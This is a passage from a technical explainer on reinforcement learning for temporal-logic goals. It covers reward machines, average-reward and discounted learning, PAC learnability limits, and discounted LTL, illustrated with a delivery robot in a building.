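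Step 4 is necessary because an accepting component can contain a loop that violates the goal. Suppose the robot can stay in a room or walk to the charger and back. The room and the charger together form an accepting component for □◇c. If every step in this component earned 1, a robot that never left the room would get the highest possible average. A simple component allows only the walk to the charger and back, so the robot has to keep visiting the charger.

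Every accepting component contains a simple one. To find one, the designer picks a state with several allowed actions and keeps an action that starts a path to an accepting state without returning to the picked state. The designer then deletes one of the other actions, drops any states the agent can no longer reach, and repeats this until each state has one action left. If a state belongs to several simple components, the machine uses the first one on a fixed list.

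In the porter example, waiting forms a simple accepting component if the porter can come. Every step of waiting then earns a reward of 1, so the average is 1 however rare the visits are. If the porter cannot come, waiting earns nothing.

A policy that maximizes the average also maximizes the probability of satisfying the goal, for two reasons. First, a policy's average never exceeds its probability of satisfying the goal. A run has an average of 1 only if it eventually keeps to one simple component, where it satisfies the goal with probability 1. Otherwise its average is 0. Second, any policy can be changed so that its new average is at least its old probability of satisfying the goal. The agent follows the old policy until it first reaches a chosen component, then takes only the allowed actions.

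The machine rewards only one way of achieving the goal. A robot that keeps returning to the charger by another route can score 0, so the reward does not reproduce the whole ordering of policies.

### Remembering which transitions have happened

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record them as they occur during the run. Its state then has three parts: the state of the automaton, the set E of product transitions seen so far, and a flag that is up or down.

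At each step, the machine computes the simple accepting components as if E contained every possible transition. It gives a reward of 1 if the flag is up and the agent is in one of these components. The flag goes down if the agent deviates from the allowed action, and goes back up whenever a new transition occurs, because it may change the components. There are finitely many transitions, so the flag can go back up only finitely often.

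The robot earns nothing during its first wait for the porter. Soon after the robot's first trip to the charger and back, E contains a complete loop through the charger, and from then on every step of waiting earns 1. The unrewarded wait may be very long, but it does not affect the average.

The machine can be wrong for a while, for example by treating a loop as safe because the robot has not yet fallen out of it. But if the robot repeats the loop forever, every transition the loop's actions can cause eventually occurs with probability 1. The paper can therefore prove the same two facts as before, which gives an optimality-preserving translation of every omega-regular goal. This answered a question Alur and colleagues had left open.

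The positive result does not contradict their proof about □◇b. That proof fixes the machine first, then constructs an environment with such long gaps between one b and the next that the machine gets it wrong. Handling longer gaps requires more machine states. In the positive result, the designer knows the environment's states and actions before building the machine. The machine also reads those states and actions directly, so it can recognise a loop of any length that fits in the environment.

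This makes the machine enormous, because it needs a separate state for every possible set E. With 10 environment states, 2 actions and a 2-state automaton, there are up to 10 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 400 product transitions, so there are up to 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton. The paper reports no experiments with either version.

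### Learning through a series of discounted problems

The product of an environment and one of these machines usually has parts that the agent cannot leave, and the standard convergence proofs for average-reward learning don't cover this case. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* therefore returns to discounting, but with a discount factor that keeps rising.

The link between the two is Blackwell optimality. The policies that stay optimal for every γ above the Blackwell discount factor are called Blackwell-optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that they exist. They also have the highest long-run average, because for any positional policy

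(1 − γ) · (discounted return) → long-run average as γ → 1.

The converse is false. Two policies that are certain to deliver have the same average, 1, under the machine for ◇d, but only the one with the shorter expected delay can be Blackwell-optimal.

Since the Blackwell discount factor depends on the unknown probabilities, the algorithm tries higher and higher values of γ. In round k, it runs a standard discounted learner with

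γ = 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Let Δ be the gap between the best average and the next best among the deterministic positional policies. Once γ is high enough, (1 − γ) times the return is within Δ/4 of the average for each of these policies. A policy with a nearly optimal return then has an average less than Δ below the best, so its average must equal the best. With probability 1, every policy the algorithm produces from some round on is therefore optimal. This settled another of Alur and colleagues' open questions, whether any algorithm learns optimal policies for all LTL goals in the limit.

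The proof does not establish when that round comes. If the hallway has a risk of one in a million per step, the learner correctly prefers the landing only once γ is above about 0.999991, which takes more than 111,000 rounds. With a smaller risk, it would take longer.

Other algorithms face a similar limit. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) prove that, in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, a learner can stop after finitely many steps with a reliable guarantee if and only if exactly one policy is Bellman-optimal. A policy is Bellman-optimal if changing the action in one state never improves the long-run average or, when the average stays the same, the rewards collected on the way.

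The problem arises when two policies have exactly the same average, because no finite amount of data can rule out that one is slightly better. Temporal goals often produce such ties, for example when two different loops both pass a charger. Boone and Tuynman also give an algorithm whose chance of recommending a wrong policy shrinks to zero even when there are ties. It treats policies as tied while their estimated difference is below a tolerance, which it slowly lowers. But it may never confirm that its current recommendation is right.

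### Learning without resets

The series of discounted problems assumes that the agent can return to the start at any time. Kazemi and colleagues study the continuing setting, in which the agent learns during a single endless run. They restrict both the goals and the environments.

The goals must be absolute liveness properties, which means that adding steps to the start of a satisfying run never makes it violate the goal. In LTL, these are the satisfiable formulas φ that are equivalent to ◇φ. Delivering eventually, parking for good and returning to the charger infinitely often are all examples. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant" is a liveness property but not an absolute one, because a run without requests or grants satisfies it until one request is added at the start. Any satisfiable goal φ has an absolute liveness version, ◇φ, but this may be much weaker. For example, the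 absolute liveness version of "never enter the stairwell" (□¬s) is ◇□¬s, which allows the robot to enter any finite number of times.

The environment must be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness goal is then always 0 or 1, because if the agent can satisfy the goal at all, it can keep trying until it succeeds. A simple reward per visit can work because this requirement excludes gambles that could leave the agent permanently unable to satisfy the goal.

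Even if the environment is communicating, its product with an automaton may not be. Take the goal "eventually stay parked for good, or eventually stay unparked for good". The automaton commits to one half of the goal and cannot switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton to its start state but leaves the robot where it is. The rewards are:

- 1 for each accepting transition of the automaton;
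- a negative number c for each reset;
- 0 for everything else.

The resets make the product communicating again. Finitely many resets are harmless, because a run satisfies an absolute liveness goal if the part after the last reset does. The penalty for each reset must be large enough to discourage endless resets. If some positional policy resets the automaton forever, once every 100 steps on average, the proof requires a penalty above 100. A safe penalty therefore depends on the unknown environment, as it did for the sink construction.

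The guarantee also covers only policies that are positional on the product, meaning they choose each action from the current product state alone. Suppose the goal is to park forever. A robot that also tracks how long it has parked could park for one step, drive around and reset the automaton, park for two steps, drive around again, and so on, parking one step longer each time. Its average reward would be the same as if it parked forever, but it would violate the goal.

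The agent learns with Differential Q-learning, a version of Q-learning for average rewards. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward. The sums of these differences measure how much better or worse than average each action is, and they stay finite without a discount.

In the first experiment, Kazemi and colleagues compared this method with the sink construction and the two-discount scheme in communicating environments, without any resets. For each method and task, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained with each for 10 million steps. On every task, the new method satisfied the goal with probability 1 under some combinations, while on many tasks the older methods failed under all of them. The older methods assume regular restarts, so the experiment shows how much they depend on restarts, not that discounting failed.

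In a second experiment, the older methods could restart, and the experimenters tuned all three by hand. The average-reward method, still without restarts, was the fastest on three of ten tasks and the slowest on three others. It took between 0.03 and 16 seconds on products with up to 15,426 states. The reset penalty was 1 on eight tasks, 2 on one and 150 on another.

The method also extends to agents that put the goal first and an average reward second. The robot that earns 1 for each step away from the charger but must return infinitely often has an optimal policy under this objective, though it had none under discounting. It can stay away for one step, then two, then three and so on, which gives a long-run average of 1 and still satisfies the goal. This policy requires unlimited memory, but a robot that always stays away for 99 steps between visits needs only finite memory and averages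 0.99.

To find such policies, their machine lets the robot collect ordinary rewards most of the time. At each step, it switches with a small probability β to a lower-reward mode that lasts until the next accepting transition. A smaller β brings the result closer to the best average but may require a larger reset penalty. The learned policies satisfied the goal with probability 1 on all seven tasks. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the best possible on six and 0.1 below it on the seventh.

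## What can be learned from samples, and goals weakened to fit

A learner that maximises a long-run average reward can eventually find the best policy, but it may never be possible to confirm that it has. With discounted rewards, events in the far future hardly affect the return, so a designer can calculate in advance how much experience the learner will need, whatever the transition probabilities are. No algorithm allows this calculation for goals such as "never enter the stairwell" or "eventually deliver", so some researchers replace them with weaker ones.

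### Probably approximately correct

The guarantee is known as PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". After each step in an unknown environment, the learner outputs its current estimate of the best policy. In the definition that Alur and colleagues use, an algorithm is PAC for a class of goals if there is a function h such that, for every environment, every goal φ in the class, every error ε > 0 and every failure probability p > 0,

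with probability at least 1 − p, at most N = h(|S|, |A|, |φ|, 1/p, 1/ε) of the output policies score more than ε below the best.

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |φ| is the size of the goal. The function h does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the owner can compute N before switching the robot on. For discounted rewards, some PAC algorithms have an N that grows only polynomially.

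### A small change in one probability

These algorithms are possible because small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in the discounted return. Suppose that at each step the estimated environment and the real one lead to different next states with probability at most η. With rewards between 0 and 1, a difference that begins at step t changes the return by at most γ^t/(1 − γ). Adding this up over all steps, the error in any policy's expected return is at most

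η · (1 + γ + γ² + …)/(1 − γ) = η/(1 − γ)².

Alur and colleagues call a goal robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, policies that are optimal after a small enough change in the transition probabilities are still within ε of optimal in the original environment. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense. For example, at γ = 0.9, changing the probabilities by η = 0.0001 changes no policy's return by more than 0.01.

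A tiny change in transition probabilities can determine whether a policy meets a safety goal. In a version of Alur and colleagues' example, the goal is to avoid the stairwell. Staying in the hallway is perfectly safe, and crossing the landing always ends in the stairwell. If each step of staying instead carries a positive risk δ of slipping into the stairwell, staying forever is certain to fail, however small δ is.

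If crossing the landing now also leads to a safe storeroom with probability δ, the only optimal policy is to cross at once, which was certain to fail in the original building. The discounted penalty changes only slightly. At γ = 0.9, the expected penalty for staying rises from 0 to just under 9δ, or 0.000009 for a risk of one in a million. Limit-average rewards are not robust either, since they can express safety goals exactly.

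### Two buildings that look the same

This sensitivity rules out a PAC algorithm for safety goals. Suppose the robot can stay in the hallway or move to the storeroom for good. In building 1, the hallway is safe, but the robot has a probability δ of falling into the stairwell at each step it spends in the storeroom. In building 2, the storeroom is safe and the hallway has this risk.

Each building has a policy that succeeds with certainty, but if ε is below 1/2, no single policy is within ε of the best in both. A policy that stays in the hallway forever with probability at least 1 − ε in building 1 leads to a fall with probability at least 1 − ε in building 2.

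Suppose that some algorithm were PAC, and let N be its limit on bad policies for such an ε and a failure probability of 0.1. Alur and colleagues derive a contradiction:

1. Consider the first K = 2N + 1 output policies, and choose δ so small that (1 − δ)^K is at least 0.9.
2. In either building, the robot then takes its first K steps without a fall with probability at least 0.9. Those steps look exactly like steps in a third building with no risk anywhere.
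3. In each building, the PAC guarantee also holds with probability at least 0.9. With probability at least 0.8, there is therefore no fall and more than half of the K policies are good for that building.
4. So in the risk-free building, most of the policies are good for building 1 with probability at least 0.8, and most are good for building 2 with probability at least 0.8. These two events cannot happen together, because no policy is good for both buildings, yet their probabilities add up to at least 1.6.

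Increasing N does not help, because the risk can always be smaller. For N = 1,000,000, a δ of 5 × 10^−8 is small enough. A similar proof works for "eventually".

### Only goals with a finite horizon

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* shows that the PAC-learnable LTL goals are exactly those whose outcome is always decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "deliver by step 3". The learner can add the step count and the relevant history to the state, assign a reward of 1 at the end of a successful run, and use a known PAC algorithm for runs of fixed length.

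For every other LTL goal, learning is impossible in this sense even if the learner can sample any action in any state without having to travel there. The proof again uses two environments. They are like two buildings, each with a lift that has two unmarked buttons. One button leads to the desk and the other to a locked cellar, and the buildings differ only in which button leads where. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing.

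Until the lift moves, the learner cannot tell the buildings apart. For any policy that keeps pressing, the probabilities of reaching the desk in the two buildings add up to 1, because the button that finally works is the right one in exactly one of them. A policy chosen before the lift has moved can therefore be nearly optimal in only one building. The lift stays still for N presses with probability (1 − p)^N, and in at least one building the learner's choice is then wrong at least half the time. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the learner needs

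N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses at p = 0.1, 1,609 at p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001, so no single N is enough for every p.

The proof extends to other goals by changing the labels. Every LTL goal without a finite horizon has a repeating pattern whose outcome can be reversed by a different continuation after any number of repetitions. For □◇c, staying at the charger forever satisfies the goal, but after any number of steps there the robot can still leave and never return. In the relabelled example, the robot is at the charger while it waits for the lift. One button leads to a place where it stays at a charger forever, and the other to a place without one. Satisfying □◇c is then the same problem as finding the right button.

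The paper also tested published algorithms, including the sink construction and the two-discount scheme. In one environment, structured like the lift example, p ranged from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For the two-discount scheme with Q-learning, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 as samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. The other algorithms and a second environment gave similar results. The paper calls the growth in required samples exponential, though the bound it proves grows only in proportion to 1/p.

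The lift environment was built to be hard, so these tests do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary tasks. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms for LTL goals often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes them learnable.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

A PAC guarantee becomes possible again if the owner knows something that rules out arbitrarily rare events. The simplest example is a lower bound p_min on every non-zero transition probability. If an action can lead to the stairwell, the probability that n tries all miss it is at most (1 − p_min)^n. Getting this bound down to 0.1% takes 688 tries when p_min = 0.01 and 6,905 when p_min = 0.001.

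Researchers have used other quantities in the same way:

- the mixing time, which is roughly how long a policy takes to reach its long-run behaviour;
- the recurrence time, which *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* lists among the requirements of earlier algorithms, and which roughly measures how quickly runs show the repeating behaviour that decides the goal;
- the expected distance to the target on runs that reach it.

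If the owner has a bound on any of these, it would rule out a lift that responds only once in a billion presses. Alternatively, an algorithm could return a policy with an error bound. That bound is always valid, but it may be 1, in which case it isn't useful.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* instead gives an algorithm that guesses p_min and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, the algorithm assumes p_min is at least 2^(−k) and sets both the allowed error and the allowed failure probability to 2^(−k). From some stage on, the assumption holds and the allowed error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so each stage k returns an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

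The algorithm therefore learns in the limit, as the average-reward method does, but the stage at which it succeeds depends on p_min and the gap, not on an external discount factor. With 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in whole percentages, the paper's worst-case bound on the gap is about 10^−98, and the allowed error does not shrink to that size until stage 326.

The learner performed much better in practice. On nine standard benchmarks, its policy settled at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success began to converge only around stage 16, so the learner had found an optimal policy long before it could verify that the policy was optimal.

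### Three weaker versions of "eventually deliver"

An owner without such knowledge can weaken the goal. Let T be the step of the first delivery, with T = ∞ if there is none. Three replacements for ◇d are:

- A deadline, which requires a delivery by step H. A policy's score is Pr(T ≤ H).
- Discounted LTL, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman proposed. A delivery at step n scores λ^n, for a discount factor λ below 1, so a policy's score is E[λ^T].
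- Geometric LTL, from Littman and colleagues' 2017 paper, in which each temporal operator expires at a random time. If "eventually" survives each step with probability λ, a policy's score is again E[λ^T], as for a run that may end at any step.

When γ = λ, the discounted and geometric versions therefore rank policies exactly as a reward of 1 for the first delivery does. The table applies the versions to the shortcut, the long way and the slow lift. The shortcut delivers at step 3 with probability 0.95 and otherwise never delivers. The long way always delivers at step 10. The slow lift comes with probability 0.01 at each step.

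| Score | Shortcut | Long way | Slow lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ◇d | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Deadline at step 5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Deadline at step 100 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Deadline at step 1,000 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.99996 |
| Discounted or geometric, λ = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Discounted or geometric, λ = 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Discounted or geometric, λ = 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.990 | 0.908 |

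With a deadline of 10 steps or more, the long way ranks above the shortcut, but the slow lift does so only if the deadline is at step 300 or later. With discounting, the slow lift ranks above the shortcut only if λ is above about 0.9995. Policies that always deliver by the deadline tie under a deadline goal, whereas discounting ranks the faster one higher.

The drawback of a deadline is that nothing after it matters. A robot that must stay out of the stairwell for 100 steps has no reason to avoid it at step 101. Alur, Bastani and colleagues pointed out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that a fixed horizon also erases the difference between recurrence and persistence. On a finite run, □◇c and ◇□c both mean only that the robot is at the charger at the last step.

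### Scores for other discounted goals

Discounted LTL gives every formula a score between 0 and 1. "Never enter the stairwell" scores 1 − λ^m if the robot first enters at step m, and 1 if it never does. "Not" turns a score x into 1 − x, "and" takes the lower of its two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

Taking the lower score prevents a fast delivery from making up for an early violation, but a late violation still has little effect on the score. At λ = 0.99, a robot that delivers at step 5 and enters the stairwell at step 500 scores 0.951 for "deliver and never enter the stairwell". A robot that delivers at step 20 and never enters scores 0.818, although only the second robot satisfies the original goal. In geometric LTL, if the two operators expire independently, the scores multiply, giving the two robots 0.945 and 0.818. Alur and colleagues prefer discounted LTL partly because they find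 the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL unclear.

Discounting can also reward delay. If the only way to the desk leads through the stairwell, no run satisfies the original goal, so every policy scores 0 on it. Under discounted LTL, the robot does best by waiting until an early delivery and a late violation are worth about the same before it goes. The wait is about 69 steps at λ = 0.99 and 693 at λ = 0.999, so a λ closer to 1 requires more memory.

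For "return to the charger infinitely often", a gap that begins at step n and lasts m steps lowers the score to at most 1 − λ^n·(1 − λ^m), and the gap that lowers it most determines the score. At λ = 0.9, five early visits score 0.41 and a visit every tenth step forever scores 0.45, so this score ranks the two correctly, unlike a reward of 1 per visit. But visits every thousandth step forever score only about 0.10, less than the five early visits. Because the score is continuous, no choice of λ avoids all such mistakes.

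### Compiling discounted LTL into a reward machine

If all the operators in a formula use the same λ, a finite reward machine with γ = λ can reproduce its score exactly on every run. Alur and colleagues build the machine from the parts of the formula:

- For a basic fact, pay 1 − λ at every step if the fact is true at step 0, and nothing otherwise. The return is then 1 or 0.
- For "not", replace each reward r with 1 − λ − r.
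- For "next", pay nothing for one step and then start the machine for the rest of the formula.
- For "or", run both machines and pay so that the total so far equals the higher of their totals. After t steps, a machine can gain at most λ^t more, so drop one that is at least that far behind.
- For "eventually", treat the formula as an endless "or" over starting times. Start a new copy of the inner machine at each step and drop the copies that can no longer win.

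"Until" needs a similar construction with both minimums and maximums. The machine stores the difference between two smaller machines' totals, divided by λ^t. This scaled difference takes only finitely many values, because each smaller machine eventually gives the same reward at every step, either 0 or 1 − λ. A non-zero difference then either stops affecting the result or grows until the lower total can no longer reach the higher one.

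For ◇d, the result gives a reward of 0 before the delivery and 1 − λ at every step from then on. If the delivery comes at step n, the discounted total is λ^n. A formula in this logic is therefore a convenient way to write a discounted reward machine, and it has the same limits as any other such machine.

### Several discount factors

With more than one discount factor, optimal behaviour can require infinite memory. Alur and colleagues prove this with an example that works as follows for the robot. It waits for a random number of steps k before a charger becomes free, charges for as many steps as it likes, and then goes to the desk for good. The goal combines a long charging period that starts early with an early delivery:

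◇□c, with λ₁ for "eventually" and λ₂ for "always", and ◇d, with λ₂, where λ₁ < λ₂.

If the robot waits k steps and then charges for j steps, the run scores the lower of λ₁^k·(1 − λ₂^j) and λ₂^(k+j). Charging longer raises the first number and lowers the second, so the best j makes them nearly equal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the robot should charge for about 74 steps after waiting 1 step, 127 after waiting 10 and 475 after waiting 50. The best charging time keeps growing with the wait, and a wait of any length has positive probability. A robot with finite memory must therefore charge for the wrong time after some waits, which lowers its expected score.

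These goals are still PAC-learnable, because nearly optimal behaviour needs only a finite horizon. If λ is the largest discount factor, steps after log ε/log λ can change the score by at most ε. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. The proof relies on storing the whole label history up to that point. Even with a single label there can be up to 2⁴⁵⁹ histories, so the proof does not give a practical method. How to compute an optimal policy for such a goal in a known environment was an open problem in 2023.

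### Open questions about reductions

Alur and colleagues listed four open problems in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solved two of them in 2024 by translating these objectives into average rewards and proving that learning in the limit is possible.

Another problem was whether a step-wise reduction, which may change the environment as well as the reward, can preserve optimality for every LTL goal. The product of an environment and a reward machine is a step-wise reduction, so the 2024 translation implies that the answer is yes for average rewards, although the paper does not mention this.

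No such reduction exists for discounted rewards. A counterexample is the hallway where staying has risk δ and crossing the landing succeeds with probability δ. The modified environment is finite, so as δ shrinks to 0, some deterministic positional policy is optimal there for infinitely many values of δ. Discounted returns change continuously with the probabilities, so this policy is also optimal at δ = 0. The reduction turns it into a single policy for the original hallway. To be optimal for the safety goal, that policy would have to cross at once when δ is above 0 and never cross when δ is 0, which is impossible.

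It remains open whether a robust reduction to discounted rewards exists when one step in the modified environment can take any number of steps in the original. The continuity argument does not apply in this case, because "stay in the hallway until something happens" has a completely different outcome at δ = 0 than at a tiny δ above 0.

This problem still appears to be open in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, which shares an author with the 2021 paper, states that the 2021 results rule out any reduction from reachability to discounted rewards. Those results do not cover steps of unlimited length, but the statement suggests that nobody had found such a reduction by May 2026. Alur and colleagues warn that even if one exists, it could be impractical to simulate because a single step might take arbitrarily long.
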